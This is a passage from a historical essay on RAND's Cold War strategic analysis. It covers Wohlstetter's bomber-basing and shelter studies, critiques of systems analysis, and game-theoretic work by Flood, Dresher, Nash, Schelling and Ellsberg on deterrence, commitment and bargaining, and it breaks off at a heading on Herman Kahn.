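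Even so, the improvement depended on the Soviets having few bombs, since an enemy can answer each extra American base with another bomb. When the team assumed that the Soviets would commit 30 bombs and 200 bombers to attacking SAC, the improved advanced bases cost more than ground refuelling but less than air refuelling. With 120 bombs and 400 bombers, the advanced bases cost as much as air refuelling. The intermediate bases did worst because they combined long flights with exposed aircraft.

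Ground refuelling was affected far less. A bomber would stop at a base near Soviet territory for only two or three hours, at irregular times, and there would be many more such bases than the traffic required. The Air Force could send feints and park dummy B-47s on the runways. A Soviet commander who bombed one of these bases would probably hit an empty airfield. The team therefore recommended keeping the bombers in the United States, with better warning, and using the overseas bases for refuelling.

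In the base study, Wohlstetter's group made progress on the specification problem by looking for a system that would still do well if their assumptions were wrong, whereas Paxson had looked for the system that scored highest on one set of assumptions. The group's approach is more useful to an air force that does not know what its enemy will have.

### What the figures rested on

The analysts wrote that they had "no reliable knowledge of what Russian capabilities will be in 1956". They assumed the figure of 120 bombs, as well as the number of Soviet bombers, how many would turn back with mechanical trouble and how many would be shot down by American fighters. The team therefore calculated ranges and drew shaded bands on its graphs instead of single lines. A separate team under R. L. Belzer confirmed the results for bases in the United States, but its check of the calculations could not show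 whether the assumptions about Soviet forces were correct.

Some conclusions depended less on these facts than others did. Bombers would be safer in the air than parked on a runway against almost any Soviet force. The estimated losses of 75 to 85 per cent depend more on these facts, and also on the assumptions that the Soviets would choose to attack SAC, coordinate a mass strike on the United States, and achieve surprise. The team calculated what such an attack could do but did not estimate whether Soviet leaders would order one.

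The 320 per cent ratio was calculated for a campaign in which the same bombers would strike repeatedly. That kind of war was already becoming outdated. By 1958 Wohlstetter thought that hydrogen bombs had made a long campaign unnecessary for the United States, and that Soviet nuclear forces had made one very unlikely to be possible. The argument for keeping bombers off exposed bases lasted longer than the war plan the team had used to compare costs.

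Wohlstetter recalled that the study used equations simple enough to solve on a slide rule, along with some Monte Carlo models, in which a computer repeats a calculation many times with random draws to see how often each result occurs. He wrote that, contrary to legend, such studies made "little or no use of game theory". In R-266, the Soviets could respond to American plans, but only in ways the analysts had thought of.

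### What the Air Force adopted

Hounshell thinks the base study probably had more effect on Air Force policy than any other RAND systems study before 1962. Wohlstetter later wrote that the Air Force decided in the early 1950s to bring many bombers home and to use its overseas bases chiefly for refuelling, especially after a strike. This is close to his team's recommendation, though he claimed only that the Air Force had adopted "some of its elements" in principle.

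It is harder to say how much of this change RAND caused. Wohlstetter and his colleagues acknowledged in 1954 that the Air Force's programme already included much of what they preferred and was moving closer to it. The heavy bombers were already due to fly from the United States with stops overseas, and some medium wings had recently switched to the same plan. The growing Soviet stockpile was pushing planners in that direction anyway.

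But the team had briefed the Air Staff extensively in 1953, and an Air Staff committee had finished its own review of the study that September. Some of the movement recorded in April 1954 may therefore have been a response to RAND. The dates fit either explanation, or a mixture in which RAND gave officers who already worried about the bases a calculation they could use in arguments with their colleagues.

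The Air Force did not adopt everything RAND had recommended. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) returned to the problem, concentrating on bases in the United States. It found that the warning system still had large gaps and that SAC was too slow to evacuate even when warned. RAND recommended some fifty measures, including alternative airfields, better communications and shelters, at a cost of about 5 per cent of planned spending on SAC and its defence. Less than $60 million of that had to be committed at once.

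This follow-up, R-290, also criticised the government's war games. In these games a Soviet attack usually devastated the United States but failed to prevent a devastating reply, which reassured officials. RAND's analysts pointed out that the organisers had fixed the amount of warning in advance. The simulated Soviet attackers often flew straight into American defences, which gave the defenders good practice but was a poor guide to what a sensible enemy would do.

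RAND used the example of Pearl Harbor to argue that the Soviets might take the risk. On 26 November 1941, officers at an Army staff conference thought a Japanese attack improbable because the hazards would be too great. Japanese planners had been debating since April whether the odds of success at Pearl Harbor were 60 to 40 in their favour or against them, and they went ahead although most of them thought the odds were unfavourable. The example, which came from research by Roberta Wohlstetter, Albert's wife, shows that a government may accept a gamble its opponent considers foolish, but not how likely a Soviet attack was.

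### When the warning runs out

The base study's main remedy would not work for long, because intercontinental missiles would arrive much sooner than bombers. Radar near the target would give two and a half to three minutes' warning, which "would barely permit even prayer", Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) wrote in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960*. They calculated that about 150 Soviet missiles could destroy over 80 per cent of SAC's bombers, using less than a third of the bombs that Air Force intelligence expected the Soviets to have in 1960.

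They proposed putting the aircraft in underground shelters, because early missiles would be inaccurate. The calculation uses a simple formula for the chance *P* that one weapon destroys one target:

*P* = 1 − (½)^((*R*/*E*)²)

Here *R* is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target, and *E* is the weapon's typical error, the distance from the aiming point within which half of all shots land. If *R* equals *E*, a shot has a one-half chance of destroying the target.

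Wohlstetter and Hoffman assumed a missile with an error of three nautical miles, about 18,200 feet, and a warhead equivalent to half a million tons of TNT. This warhead would destroy an unprotected bomber up to 17,400 feet away (*R*), so the chance of destruction, *P*, is a little under one half. An underground shelter able to withstand 55 pounds per square inch would reduce *R* to about 3,600 feet and *P* to under 3 per cent. A much tougher shelter would reduce *R* to about 600 feet and *P* to less than one in a thousand. *P* depends on the square of the ratio of *R* to the missile's error, so when *P* is small, halving *R* cuts it to about a quarter.

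The moderate shelter would cost about $567,000 to build. A salvo of 300 missiles would destroy 30 per cent of the bombers in these shelters and about 2 per cent of those in the tougher kind. Nobody yet knew what the tougher shelter would cost or whether engineers could build it.

The same formula shows how this defence could fail. Wohlstetter and Hoffman imagined a bomber crew delivering a 25-megaton bomb with an error of 1,500 feet. The bomb would destroy even the toughest shelter within 1,800 feet, which gives *P* a value of about 63 per cent. They concluded that SAC needed both shelters against missiles and warning against bombers. Wohlstetter later wrote that his group had expected missiles to become accurate enough by the end of the 1960s to defeat the shelters too.

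These calculations changed how RAND's analysts thought about the size of the force. Buying more unprotected bombers would not necessarily deter an attack, and might encourage one. RAND argued in 1956 that the Soviets could win against a large, unprotected SAC if and only if they struck first, so they would have to try. In the 1954 paper, Wohlstetter and Hoffman had noticed that an American government with a fragile force would also be tempted to strike early. RAND thought that both countries could protect their forces, and considered this the most important source of strategic stability.

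### "The Delicate Balance of Terror"

Most of this work was secret, but in 1958 Wohlstetter put the general argument into an unclassified essay, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. Americans had rushed to build more missiles and bombers after the Soviets launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. Yet most writers on strategy still thought a general nuclear war was extremely unlikely because both sides had hydrogen bombs, and they often cited Oppenheimer's comparison of the two powers to scorpions in a bottle. Wohlstetter (1958) replied that deterrence "is not automatic". Counting the weapons a country owns before an attack does not show whether it could deliver a second strike.

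Wohlstetter took an example from the journalist Richard Rovere, who had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Rovere had assumed that the bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter supposed that the ten bombers were at separate sites, each in a shelter that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater. Even then, he calculated, any given bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a Soviet attack.

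Other writers overestimated the number of bases. The columnist Joseph Alsop believed that a Soviet attack would have to hit at least 400 SAC bases in the NATO countries alone, and Wohlstetter replied that this was more than ten times the real number. He also complained that Western writers liked to imagine the Soviets attacking over the Arctic with a mass of bombers, after days of visible preparation. He called such plans "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies".

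He then listed six hurdles that any retaliatory force has to clear:

1. It has to operate in peacetime for years, at a bearable cost and without accidents. Missiles moving on trucks might be hard to hit, but European governments would not want them on their roads.
2. It has to survive the enemy's attack. Many people believed that a third of SAC's bombers were always in the air, but public figures from 1956 showed that the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, about 4 per cent of the time.
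3. Someone has to decide to retaliate and get the order through. Submarines hide well, but an enemy can jam long-distance radio and destroy command centres.
4. The bombers need enough fuel to reach their targets. Most American bombers of the early 1960s would still have to land somewhere overseas, or rely on tankers that did.
5. They have to get through fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Small missiles that are easy to hide carry fewer decoys.
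6. They have to destroy the target despite its shelters. Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people in a city of 900,000 without shelters, but with good shelters the attacker would need about sixty, and with deep rock shelters over a thousand.

A force has to clear all six hurdles, so the losses compound. If 80 per cent of the weapons get past each hurdle, only about 260 of a thousand get past all six. If the enemy finds a way to reduce survival at one hurdle to 10 per cent, about 33 are left. An enemy will look for the force's weakest point, and protecting the force there can be worth much more than enlarging it.

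Wohlstetter applied the list to Thor and Jupiter, two missiles that the United States was about to place in Europe in answer to the Soviet ones. The Soviet Union could deliver fifty to a hundred times as much explosive power on these nearby bases as on America. The missiles used liquid oxygen, which could not stay in them for long, so crews could not fire them immediately. A commander can send up a bomber on an uncertain warning and order it back, but cannot safely recall a missile. Governments would therefore take longer to decide to fire, especially if two of them had to agree. The missiles matched what the Soviets had, which helped the alliance's confidence, but they did little to help the United States strike second.

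The essay also considered the harm a government might expect from waiting, which Brodie's 1946 argument had left out. Wohlstetter wrote that deterrence "is a matter of comparative risks". Soviet leaders facing a revolt in Eastern Europe, defeat in a smaller war or an American attack might think that striking first was safer. He also did not accept that nuclear war necessarily meant extinction for the attacker. Russia had recovered after losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War, and he could imagine circumstances in which Soviet leaders might expect to lose considerably fewer in a nuclear war.

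Someone who agreed with Brodie could accept all six hurdles and still disagree with Wohlstetter about deterrence. If 33 hydrogen bombs reach 33 Soviet cities, that may be more than any government would risk, even if the force started with a thousand. Wohlstetter needed to show that Soviet leaders might find such losses bearable, and his evidence was the wartime death toll and some "quite plausible circumstances". His figures for missiles and shelters are far more exact than his account of how those leaders would choose. His argument about vulnerability depends on that account, because the number of bombs that must survive depends on how many are enough to deter.

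The essay also warned about missiles that the Soviets did not yet have in large numbers, and the fear of a "missile gap" that followed proved exaggerated. Wohlstetter had better evidence for his doubts about weapons-makers' forecasts. His colleagues had reviewed early claims about aircraft and missiles and found large errors, nearly all of them optimistic. The estimated cost of one missile rose from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. A systems analysis that used the 1949 figure would have made that missile look like a great bargain.

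### The pitfalls its practitioners knew

RAND's own staff published some of the sharpest criticism of the method. In the same year as R-266, the economists Alchian and Kessel (1954) warned in *A Proper Role of Systems Analysis* that systems analyses, as the Air Force was then using them, might "do more harm than good" in decisions about aircraft.

Herman Kahn and his colleague Irwin Mann compiled a list of ten common pitfalls in 1957. Their handbook, *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, shows how a careful calculation can go wrong, using a worked example reprinted on the blog Isegoria. Kahn and Mann designed an imaginary air defence, then gave the enemy a missile that bombers could launch from beyond the reach of the local defences, so the money spent on those defences was wasted. They expected readers to call this cheating, since they had promised to stick to one model. They answered that they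 had stuck to it, but "it may be disastrous when the enemy doesn't."

The attacker in their example also lost accuracy by launching missiles from further away. An analyst therefore has to recalculate the whole contest after each new move, and cannot simply dismiss the defence. Wohlstetter and Hoffman had re-examined the base study, R-266, in a similar way. It covered the years 1956 to 1961, and they quickly tested its recommendations against a missile that would arrive with almost no warning. The recommendations failed, so they looked for others.

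Checking the arithmetic does not protect an analyst from this kind of mistake, because a correct calculation can answer the wrong question. RAND's *Pitfalls of analysis* (1959) stressed that the question, not the model, was important, and that analysts should create new alternatives as well as eliminate old ones. RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design* warns that analysts forget this because they spend most of their time manipulating models, which is also the easiest part to teach. The paper observes that good handwriting does not guarantee a good novel. The base study owed much of its success to an alternative that suited the problem. If Wohlstetter's team had compared only tankers with overseas operating bases, it could have calculated perfectly and still recommended a poor system.

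Other weaknesses are harder to fix with a better alternative. In *Some Problems Associated with Systems Analysis*, Quade (1966) listed the choice of a measure of effectiveness, the treatment of uncertainty, factors that can't be quantified, and the analyst's own bias. Paxson's study had failed about sixteen years earlier over its choice of measure. R-266 handled uncertainty about Soviet bombs by trying several numbers, but this method works only for quantities that analysts know they are uncertain about.

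More than thirty years after the base study, Hodges and Pyles (1990) argued in another RAND report, *Onward Through the Fog*, that analysts still commonly omitted crucial sources of uncertainty and neglected how well a system could respond to the unexpected. They thought these omissions systematically biased the results. If an analyst assumes that events will go as planned, a system that can adapt to surprises looks like an unnecessary expense.

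## Game theory: Schelling, Ellsberg and bargaining

A systems analyst had to assume what the Soviets would do before calculating anything else. Game theory seemed to offer a way to work out both sides' choices together when each side's best choice depended on the other's. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a book-length account of the theory in 1944, and John Williams's enthusiasm for it had helped bring social scientists to RAND.

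The players in a game are those who make the choices, such as two pilots or two governments. A strategy is a plan that covers every situation a player might face. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. In an equilibrium, no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. John Nash, a mathematician who worked with RAND, proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random.

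### From duels to nuclear war

Von Neumann's strongest results concerned zero-sum games between two players, in which one gains exactly what the other loses. He proved that each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average result whatever the opponent does, and that neither can guarantee a better one.

Game theory suits a duel between two fighter aircraft. The pilots fly at each other with one shot each, and their chance of hitting grows as the distance shrinks. If one fires and misses, the other can wait until he is certain to hit. Suppose both are equally good shots. When the chance of a hit is 30 per cent, a pilot who fires wins 30 per cent of the time, but one who lets his opponent fire first wins 70 per cent of the time, so he should wait. When the chance is 60 per cent, he wins only 40 per cent of the time if he lets his opponent fire first. The two choices are equally good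 at 50 per cent, so both pilots should fire then. The calculation requires accuracy figures, which an air force can measure, but no knowledge of the other pilot's character.

Both governments can lose nearly everything in a nuclear war, and both would rather avoid it. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, wrote that pure conflict is a special case that would hardly arise outside a war of extermination. He called most conflicts mixed-motive games, because the opponents also share an interest in avoiding the worst outcomes. A pilot or a poker player should hide his plans, but a government that wants to deter an attack has to make sure the enemy knows how it will respond. Morgenstern nevertheless compared the Cold War to poker, which is zero-sum between two players, in a 1961 magazine article called "The Cold War is Cold Poker", cited in *The Science of Strategy*.

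### A hundred plays at RAND

In January 1950 two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, tested whether people choose equilibrium strategies in a game that is not zero-sum. Their players were Williams and Armen Alchian, the economist who later warned the Air Force about systems analysis. The two played the game a hundred times for pennies, each choosing between two options on every play without talking. Later writers call these options cooperating and defecting.

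| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | Alchian ½, Williams 1 | Alchian −1, Williams 2 |
| **Alchian defects** | Alchian 1, Williams −1 | Alchian 0, Williams ½ |

On any single play, Alchian earns more by defecting, whatever Williams does. He gets 1 cent instead of ½ if Williams cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if Williams defects. Williams also earns more by defecting, getting 2 cents instead of 1 if Alchian cooperates, and ½ instead of −1 if Alchian defects. But over a hundred plays, both earn more if they always cooperate than if they always defect. Alchian earns 50 cents instead of nothing, and Williams earns a dollar instead of 50 cents.

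According to *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, a Stanford web page, Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, gives their earnings as 40 cents and 65 cents. Together, these figures imply that both men cooperated on 60 plays, both defected on 14, Alchian alone defected on 18, and Williams alone defected on 8.

Williams saw early that cooperating was worthwhile, and Alchian saw it after about ten plays. But Alchian still defected occasionally because Williams was earning twice as much. If Alchian had defected once after every four rounds of cooperation and Williams had tolerated it, each would have finished with 60 cents, which was slightly better for Alchian than steady cooperation and much worse for Williams. Williams retaliated. *fairness vs goodness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the notes both players kept during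 the game. "He's crazy. I'll teach him the hard way," Williams wrote, while Alchian complained, "He won't share." They both cooperated on every play from 83 to 98. Alchian defected on play 99, and both defected on the last.

Flood and Dresher concluded that people do not generally play equilibrium strategies, and that a split-the-difference rule described their behaviour better. Flood's *Some Experimental Games* (1958), which covers six experiments, applied the same rule to haggling over a used car.

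Nash disagreed. He said that a hundred plays against the same partner are one long game, because a player can punish a defection on the next play. If nobody knew when the game would end, it would be an equilibrium for each player to cooperate until the other defected and then always defect. But when both know that play 100 is the last, nobody can punish a defection on it, so both should defect. Cooperating on play 99 then gains them nothing either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first play. Nash thought that a hundred plays were too many for anyone to reason all the way back, so he expected cooperation with some aggression near the end. The two players did roughly that, although he was struck by how inefficiently they had played. Flood and Dresher printed his comments and kept their own interpretation.

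The game soon became known as the "prisoner's dilemma", from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. Each goes free if he accuses the other and the other does not accuse him. More than a thousand articles on the game appeared in the 1960s and 1970s, according to a count cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Early experiments gave contradictory results. In a RAND paper, *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Lave (1960) discussed recent experiments that found little cooperation, and attributed the contradictions mainly to differences in how economists and psychologists ran the experiments.

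Alchian and Williams were a single pair of clever players with only pennies at stake, so their game is weak evidence about governments. Nash's comment is more useful. Building weapons year after year resembles a long game, in which each government can respond to the other's previous move. An all-out nuclear attack is more like play 100, the last of the game.

### When striking first pays

The case for striking first does not require anyone to want a war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that peace costs a government nothing, that suffering a surprise attack costs 100, and that striking first costs 40 because some enemy weapons survive to hit back. Let *p* be the chance that the enemy is about to attack. Waiting then has an expected cost of 100 × *p*, and striking costs 40 either way. The government does better by striking if

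100 × *p* > 40, or *p* > 0.4.

If both countries put their missiles underground or in submarines, a first strike destroys few of them and the reply is devastating. If the loss from striking first is now 90, the threshold rises to 0.9. The enemy's intentions may be the same as before, but the government can be much more afraid of an attack without striking first. This is why Wohlstetter's bomber shelters mattered even to someone who thought a Soviet attack unlikely.

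The calculation takes *p* as given, but *p* depends partly on what the enemy thinks. Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both might prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and asked whether it could drive two rational players to war.

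Schelling's first model suggested that mutual suspicion could not build up by degrees. He gave each player a fixed chance of attacking without good reason, through madness or a mistake, and assumed that both players knew both chances. Peace was worth 1, a successful surprise attack ½, suffering one −½, and a simultaneous attack 0. If each side has a 20 per cent chance of attacking without good reason, waiting is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.40. Each side can see that the other will choose to wait, so worrying about the other's worries gives neither a further reason to attack. If the chance for one side is 80 per cent, the other side does better to attack, and the first side, seeing this, attacks too. The risk of attack therefore either stays where it started or becomes a certainty.

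Schelling restored the gradual build-up of fear by assuming that each side's warning system makes mistakes. A radar crew may mistake incoming bombers for seagulls, or seagulls for bombers, and for a given budget a government can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A government that fears an attack will tell its crews to act on weaker evidence. That raises the chance that it will attack by mistake, so the other government has more to fear and does the same.

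Suppose that each government starts with a 5 per cent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, and that each adds half a point to its chance of attacking by mistake for every point of risk it sees in the other. The risk climbs from 5 to 7.5 to 8.75 and settles at 10 per cent. If each adds nine-tenths of a point instead, the risk settles at 50 per cent. That is above the threshold of 40 per cent, so both cautious governments have reason to strike. With protected forces and a threshold of 90 per cent, neither would have reason to strike. They could also safely wait for better evidence, which would weaken the build-up of risk.

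These numbers are invented, and Schelling offered no real ones. Nobody knew how much more readily a Soviet or American radar crew would report an attack during a crisis. Schelling's model showed how rational people could make each other increasingly afraid, but not how close the two countries were to doing so.

Both governments would gain by making their warning systems less sensitive, but neither could check what orders the other had given its crews. Schelling therefore looked for steps that each side could see the other take. A country might limit its own ability to launch a surprise attack, or pay for the other side's warning system. He compared this to two business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on their shared vault, so that if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

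He also concluded that two large equal missile forces may be safer than two small ones, which surprised advocates of disarmament. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack to deter its enemy, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of them. If the country owns 200 missiles, the enemy needs a little over 200 to leave fewer than 100. If it owns 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it owns 800, more than 2,400. The argument depends on each attacking missile destroying at most one target. If a missile carried ten warheads, each with an even chance, the enemy would need only about 240 missiles against a force of 800.

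By Schelling's logic, a weapon that can only kill civilians is safer for both sides than one that can destroy missiles, because it gives its owner no reason to strike first. He even suggested that Americans should look hard for ways to detect submarines while hoping that none existed. Counterforce targeting is attractive because it might spare cities, but the accurate weapons it requires also make the other side fear a first strike.

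### Ellsberg's critical risk

Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, applied similar arithmetic to threats. In March 1959 he gave a lecture series in Boston called "The Art of Coercion", with talks on "The Theory and Practice of Blackmail" and "The Political Uses of Madness". He didn't turn the blackmail lecture into a paper until 1968, after people kept asking for it.

Ellsberg's critical risk is the highest chance of punishment that the victim of a threat would accept to resist it. Suppose the victim loses 40 by giving in, 100 if punished, and nothing by resisting a blackmailer who is bluffing. The victim should resist as long as the chance of punishment is below 40/100, or 0.4. The calculation is the same as for a first strike, with giving in taking the place of striking first.

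The ratio shows three ways a blackmailer can make his victim more likely to give in. He can demand less, threaten something worse, or make the victim more certain that he means it. If the victim would lose only 10 by giving in, for example, a chance of punishment above 10 per cent is enough. A threat that would also ruin the blackmailer is hard to believe if he seems calm, so he may gain by seeming a little mad. Brodie's 1946 argument that even a small chance of losing its own cities should deter an attacker also rested on a critical risk.

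In *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, an attack on the strategists published in the magazine *Dissent*, Green objected that game theory requires numerical values, which nobody can assign to things like national survival. The objection applies less to critical risk, which requires only a ratio and not exact values. But the blackmailer has to guess the victim's ratio, which is hardest when the victim is a government whose leaders disagree.

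### Commitment

Once a country has been attacked, carrying out its threat to retaliate may only make things worse for it, and the attacker knows this. Schelling's answer was commitment, which means deliberately giving up the freedom to back down. An army that burns the bridges behind it can't retreat, so its enemy must decide whether to face troops who will certainly fight.

The blackmail example shows why it can help to make one's own options worse. A victim who would pay 40 to avoid losing 100 is an easy target. If the law adds a fine of 70 for paying blackmailers, paying costs 110, and the victim will refuse. A blackmailer who understands the law will not make the threat. Schelling cited England, which once severely punished people who bought off the pirates raiding its coast. He argued that the secret ballot protects voters in a similar way, because there is no point in intimidating someone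 who cannot prove how he voted.

Schelling thought American troops in Europe served as a "trip wire". Nobody expected them to defeat the Soviet army, but an invasion would kill Americans and leave Washington almost no way of staying out of the war.

Commitment works best for preventing an action. If a driver parks across a road, the next driver has to decide whether to crash. Forcing someone to act is harder, because the person making the threat has to start something that does harm until the other complies. Schelling called such threats "compellent". In her introduction to a 2020 edition of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), Anne-Marie Slaughter explains that they also need a deadline, whereas a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely. The American bombing of North Vietnam later tested whether governments could use such threats in practice.

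The danger is that both sides may commit themselves. Schelling listed this as one way a war could start, with two governments taking positions they cannot abandon and each misjudging how firmly the other is bound. The arithmetic can show that a commitment helps the side that makes it if the other side sees it in time, but not whether the other side will see it.

### Bargaining without talking

Schelling also studied how people reach agreement when they cannot speak. In one of his puzzles, two people have to meet in New York City without having arranged a place. More than half of his respondents, who were probably mostly from New Haven, Connecticut, chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon as the time. When he asked people to name heads or tails and match a partner's choice, 36 said heads and 6 said tails.

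None of these answers is better than the others until enough people expect it. Schelling called an answer a focal point if it stands out to both people and each expects the other to notice it. What stands out depends on who they are. A mathematician might look for a lost partner at the centre of gravity of an irregular field, but most people would not think to look there.

Focal points also worked when the players' interests conflicted. Two players could share $100 if their written claims totaled no more than that, and 36 out of 40 claimed $50. In another game, two commanders had to send troops to occupy territory on a map without the troops meeting. Of the 22 people who played one commander, 14 drew their line exactly along a river on the map, as did most of those who played the other. Nearly all the remaining players drew lines that differed from one another.

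Small details could change how players divided money. Schelling told two players with incomes of $100 and $150 to divide a tax bill of $25 between them. Mathematically this is the same as dividing a prize, but most players split the bill 10 to 15, in proportion to income. When he added facts about family size and spending habits, which left the payoffs unchanged, most people went back to equal shares.

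Schelling used these results to think about limited war. Two armies that cannot negotiate may still keep a war within bounds if there is an obvious limit, such as a river or a refusal to use nuclear weapons. The firebreak that Brodie attacked in 1965 was such a focal point. A rule such as "only small nuclear weapons" works less well, because the two sides might draw the line in different places.

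Fairness may explain some of the results. The players who claimed $50 may have thought it fair, in which case the experiment is weaker evidence of how enemies would behave. Roth describes an early experiment by Nash and three colleagues in which players also agreed on equal shares. The four advised experimenters to use lopsided games, which have no obviously fair division. Fairness cannot explain why people chose heads, noon or Grand Central Station, but the players in those puzzles were not in conflict.

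Green's objection was stronger. Schelling's players came from the same culture, had little at stake and did not dislike each other. Schelling therefore could not tell whether they agreed because of the way conflicts work or because they already thought alike. The psychologist Morton Deutsch stirred up something like real hostility in similar experiments and tentatively reached the opposite conclusions. Schelling had admitted that his sample was "unscientific" and that nobody could simulate a limited war in a laboratory. His experiments show that silent agreement is possible but offer little help in predicting whether Soviet and American generals would manage it.

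### The threat that leaves something to chance

Commitment cannot make every nuclear threat credible. Few governments would want to bind themselves to all-out war over a minor dispute, and their enemies know it. Schelling proposed that a government could instead threaten to raise the risk of a nuclear war that nobody intended.

An example with invented numbers shows why this might work. Suppose that each side would lose 500 in an all-out war, that seizing a territory is worth 10 to the Soviet Union, and that keeping it is worth 30 to the United States. Washington would never choose certain war to save something worth 30. But suppose it sends troops there, creating a 4 per cent chance that fighting will escalate to all-out war. That risk is an expected loss of 20 for each side, which is more than the territory is worth to the Soviets but less than it is worth to the Americans. In Ellsberg's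 terms, the critical risk is 2 per cent for the Soviets and 6 per cent for the Americans, and any risk in between should keep the Soviets out.

The government must not be fully in control of the outcome, because if it only says that it *may* retaliate, the enemy will guess that it will prefer not to. Schelling imagined a box with a roulette wheel that would spin once a day and start a war if it hit a certain number. The owner could not stop it until the enemy met his demands. Real governments have no such box, but Schelling thought that crises create much the same risk, because officials act on poor information and their decisions may depend on who happens to be in the room.

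Schelling described the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery, rather than the cliff edge most people pictured. Nobody on the slope knows exactly where he will fall. In brinkmanship, a country walks onto the slope roped to its enemy, so a fall would take both countries down.

Schelling saw a different purpose for limited war than most people, who thought that NATO's troops should try to stop a Soviet advance or at least inflict heavy losses. He argued that even a fight the troops could not win might deter the Soviets, because any fighting between the great powers raises the risk of a larger war. He compared Western forces in Europe to a series of trip wires, each more likely than the last to set off a general war. He also thought that the American landing in Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky, but he offered no evidence about Soviet thinking, and the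 landing could have ended just as quietly if Moscow had never meant to intervene.

The main difficulty is that nobody can measure the risk. If a 4 per cent risk is a sensible threat and a 40 per cent risk is a disaster, leaders need to know which they are creating, and they cannot learn this from a crisis that ends peacefully. Schelling himself noted that someone who survives one game of Russian roulette has not learned that it is safe.

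This idea is also in tension with his work on surprise attack. To make a first strike less likely, he wanted governments to protect their weapons and reduce false alarms, but his threats got their force from the risk of accidental war. The two are compatible if protected weapons let a crisis get somewhat worse without tempting anyone to strike at once. Still, a perfectly safe system would remove the risk that these threats depend on, so a government that relies on them has a reason not to make the system as safe as it could.

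### How much of it was game theory

Schelling's ideas became some of the best known in nuclear strategy. He did not regard them as applied mathematics, though many readers did. In 1960 he wrote that in international strategy "the promise of game theory is so far unfulfilled." In his view, the theory had helped people to state problems clearly but was too abstract to have much to do with deterrence. He blamed social scientists for being too willing to treat strategy as a branch of mathematics, not the mathematics itself.

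He also showed how quickly a formal analysis could become unmanageable. In a game where each player has only three choices, he let the players commit themselves in various ways before choosing. The full table of strategies then had more than a googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) columns.

Some of the results in this tradition are proofs or simple calculations. The pilots' firing distance follows from the accuracy figures, and the threshold for a first strike follows from the payoffs. Schelling's surprise-attack model is another such result, and it shows that formal work could correct intuition. He had expected suspicion to build on itself, but found that it would not among perfectly informed calculators. He only then looked for what was missing and arrived at the faulty warning system.

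Schelling insisted that the study of bargaining had to be partly empirical, because focal points depend on two people recognising the same hint, and nobody can deduce whether they will. He compared such a deduction to trying to prove by logic that a joke is funny.

Schelling applied his ideas to Soviet leaders by analogy. He drew on gangsters, traffic, blackmail and his own children, because a principle that is hard to see in international affairs may be obvious in a family. Such analogies are a good way to find ideas, but they cannot show that Khrushchev would respond to a threat as a child does, or that governments calculate as the models require. Critics attacked the assumption about governments on several grounds.

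Green thought the strategists were hiding this gap. He found Schelling's version of game theory more impressive than the formal one for practical purposes. But he complained that *The Strategy of Conflict* mixed experiments with remarks about limited war and brinkmanship, which made policies Schelling already favoured seem to rest on science. He quoted Schelling's statement that pure and applied research had never been separate in his thinking. The charge is a fair warning to readers, but it is odd to accuse Schelling of hiding the limits of game theory, since he stated them in his first chapter.

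Formal game theory seems to have had little direct effect on nuclear policy. Wohlstetter said the RAND studies that changed bomber basing made hardly any use of it. Schelling wrote in a 1980 preface that he had been mistaken to hope game theorists would turn to practical problems, since most had stayed with the mathematics. When he put a few two-by-two tables into an article on arms control, the journal's editor made him take them out to avoid intimidating readers.

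Schelling's concepts spread further than the tables did. During the Berlin crisis of 1961 he wrote a paper on nuclear strategy that the State Department later printed among its historical documents. In the 1980 preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, he recalled a visit from John Strachey, a former British defence minister who was writing a book on disarmament. Strachey told him how much the book had helped, and Schelling tried to guess which of his more sophisticated ideas had made the difference. Strachey had instead learned from it that two enemies could have both conflicting and common interests in the same quarrel, and that these were inseparable.

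## Scenarios and war games: Kahn on fighting and surviving nuclear war

Nobody could test ideas about nuclear war by experiment, the way Schelling could test whether two strangers would meet at Grand Central Station. Herman Kahn, the RAND physicist who had turned to strategy, had data from weapons tests, the records of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the history of countries that had recovered from ordinary wars. None of this covered hundreds of hydrogen bombs falling within a few hours. To fill the gap, Kahn used scenarios, invented but detailed accounts of how a crisis or war might unfold, and some of his colleagues used games in which people played governments.

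Kahn published his main work, *On Thermonuclear War*, in 1960. It grew out of twelve hours of lectures at Princeton and sold 30,000 copies. *Herman Kahn*, a compendium of Kahn's writings by John Wohlstetter (2010), includes several passages in which Kahn admits how little anyone knew. (John Wohlstetter is not the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter.) Kahn wrote that the results of a missile attack "are not really mathematically predictable", even when the missiles have passed their tests. He used numbers anyway, because he thought people could not communicate even a hunch accurately without them. He tried to soften them with words like "about" and "might". In 1965 he added that nuclear war was so far from experience that history offered few useful analogies.

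### A crisis over Berlin

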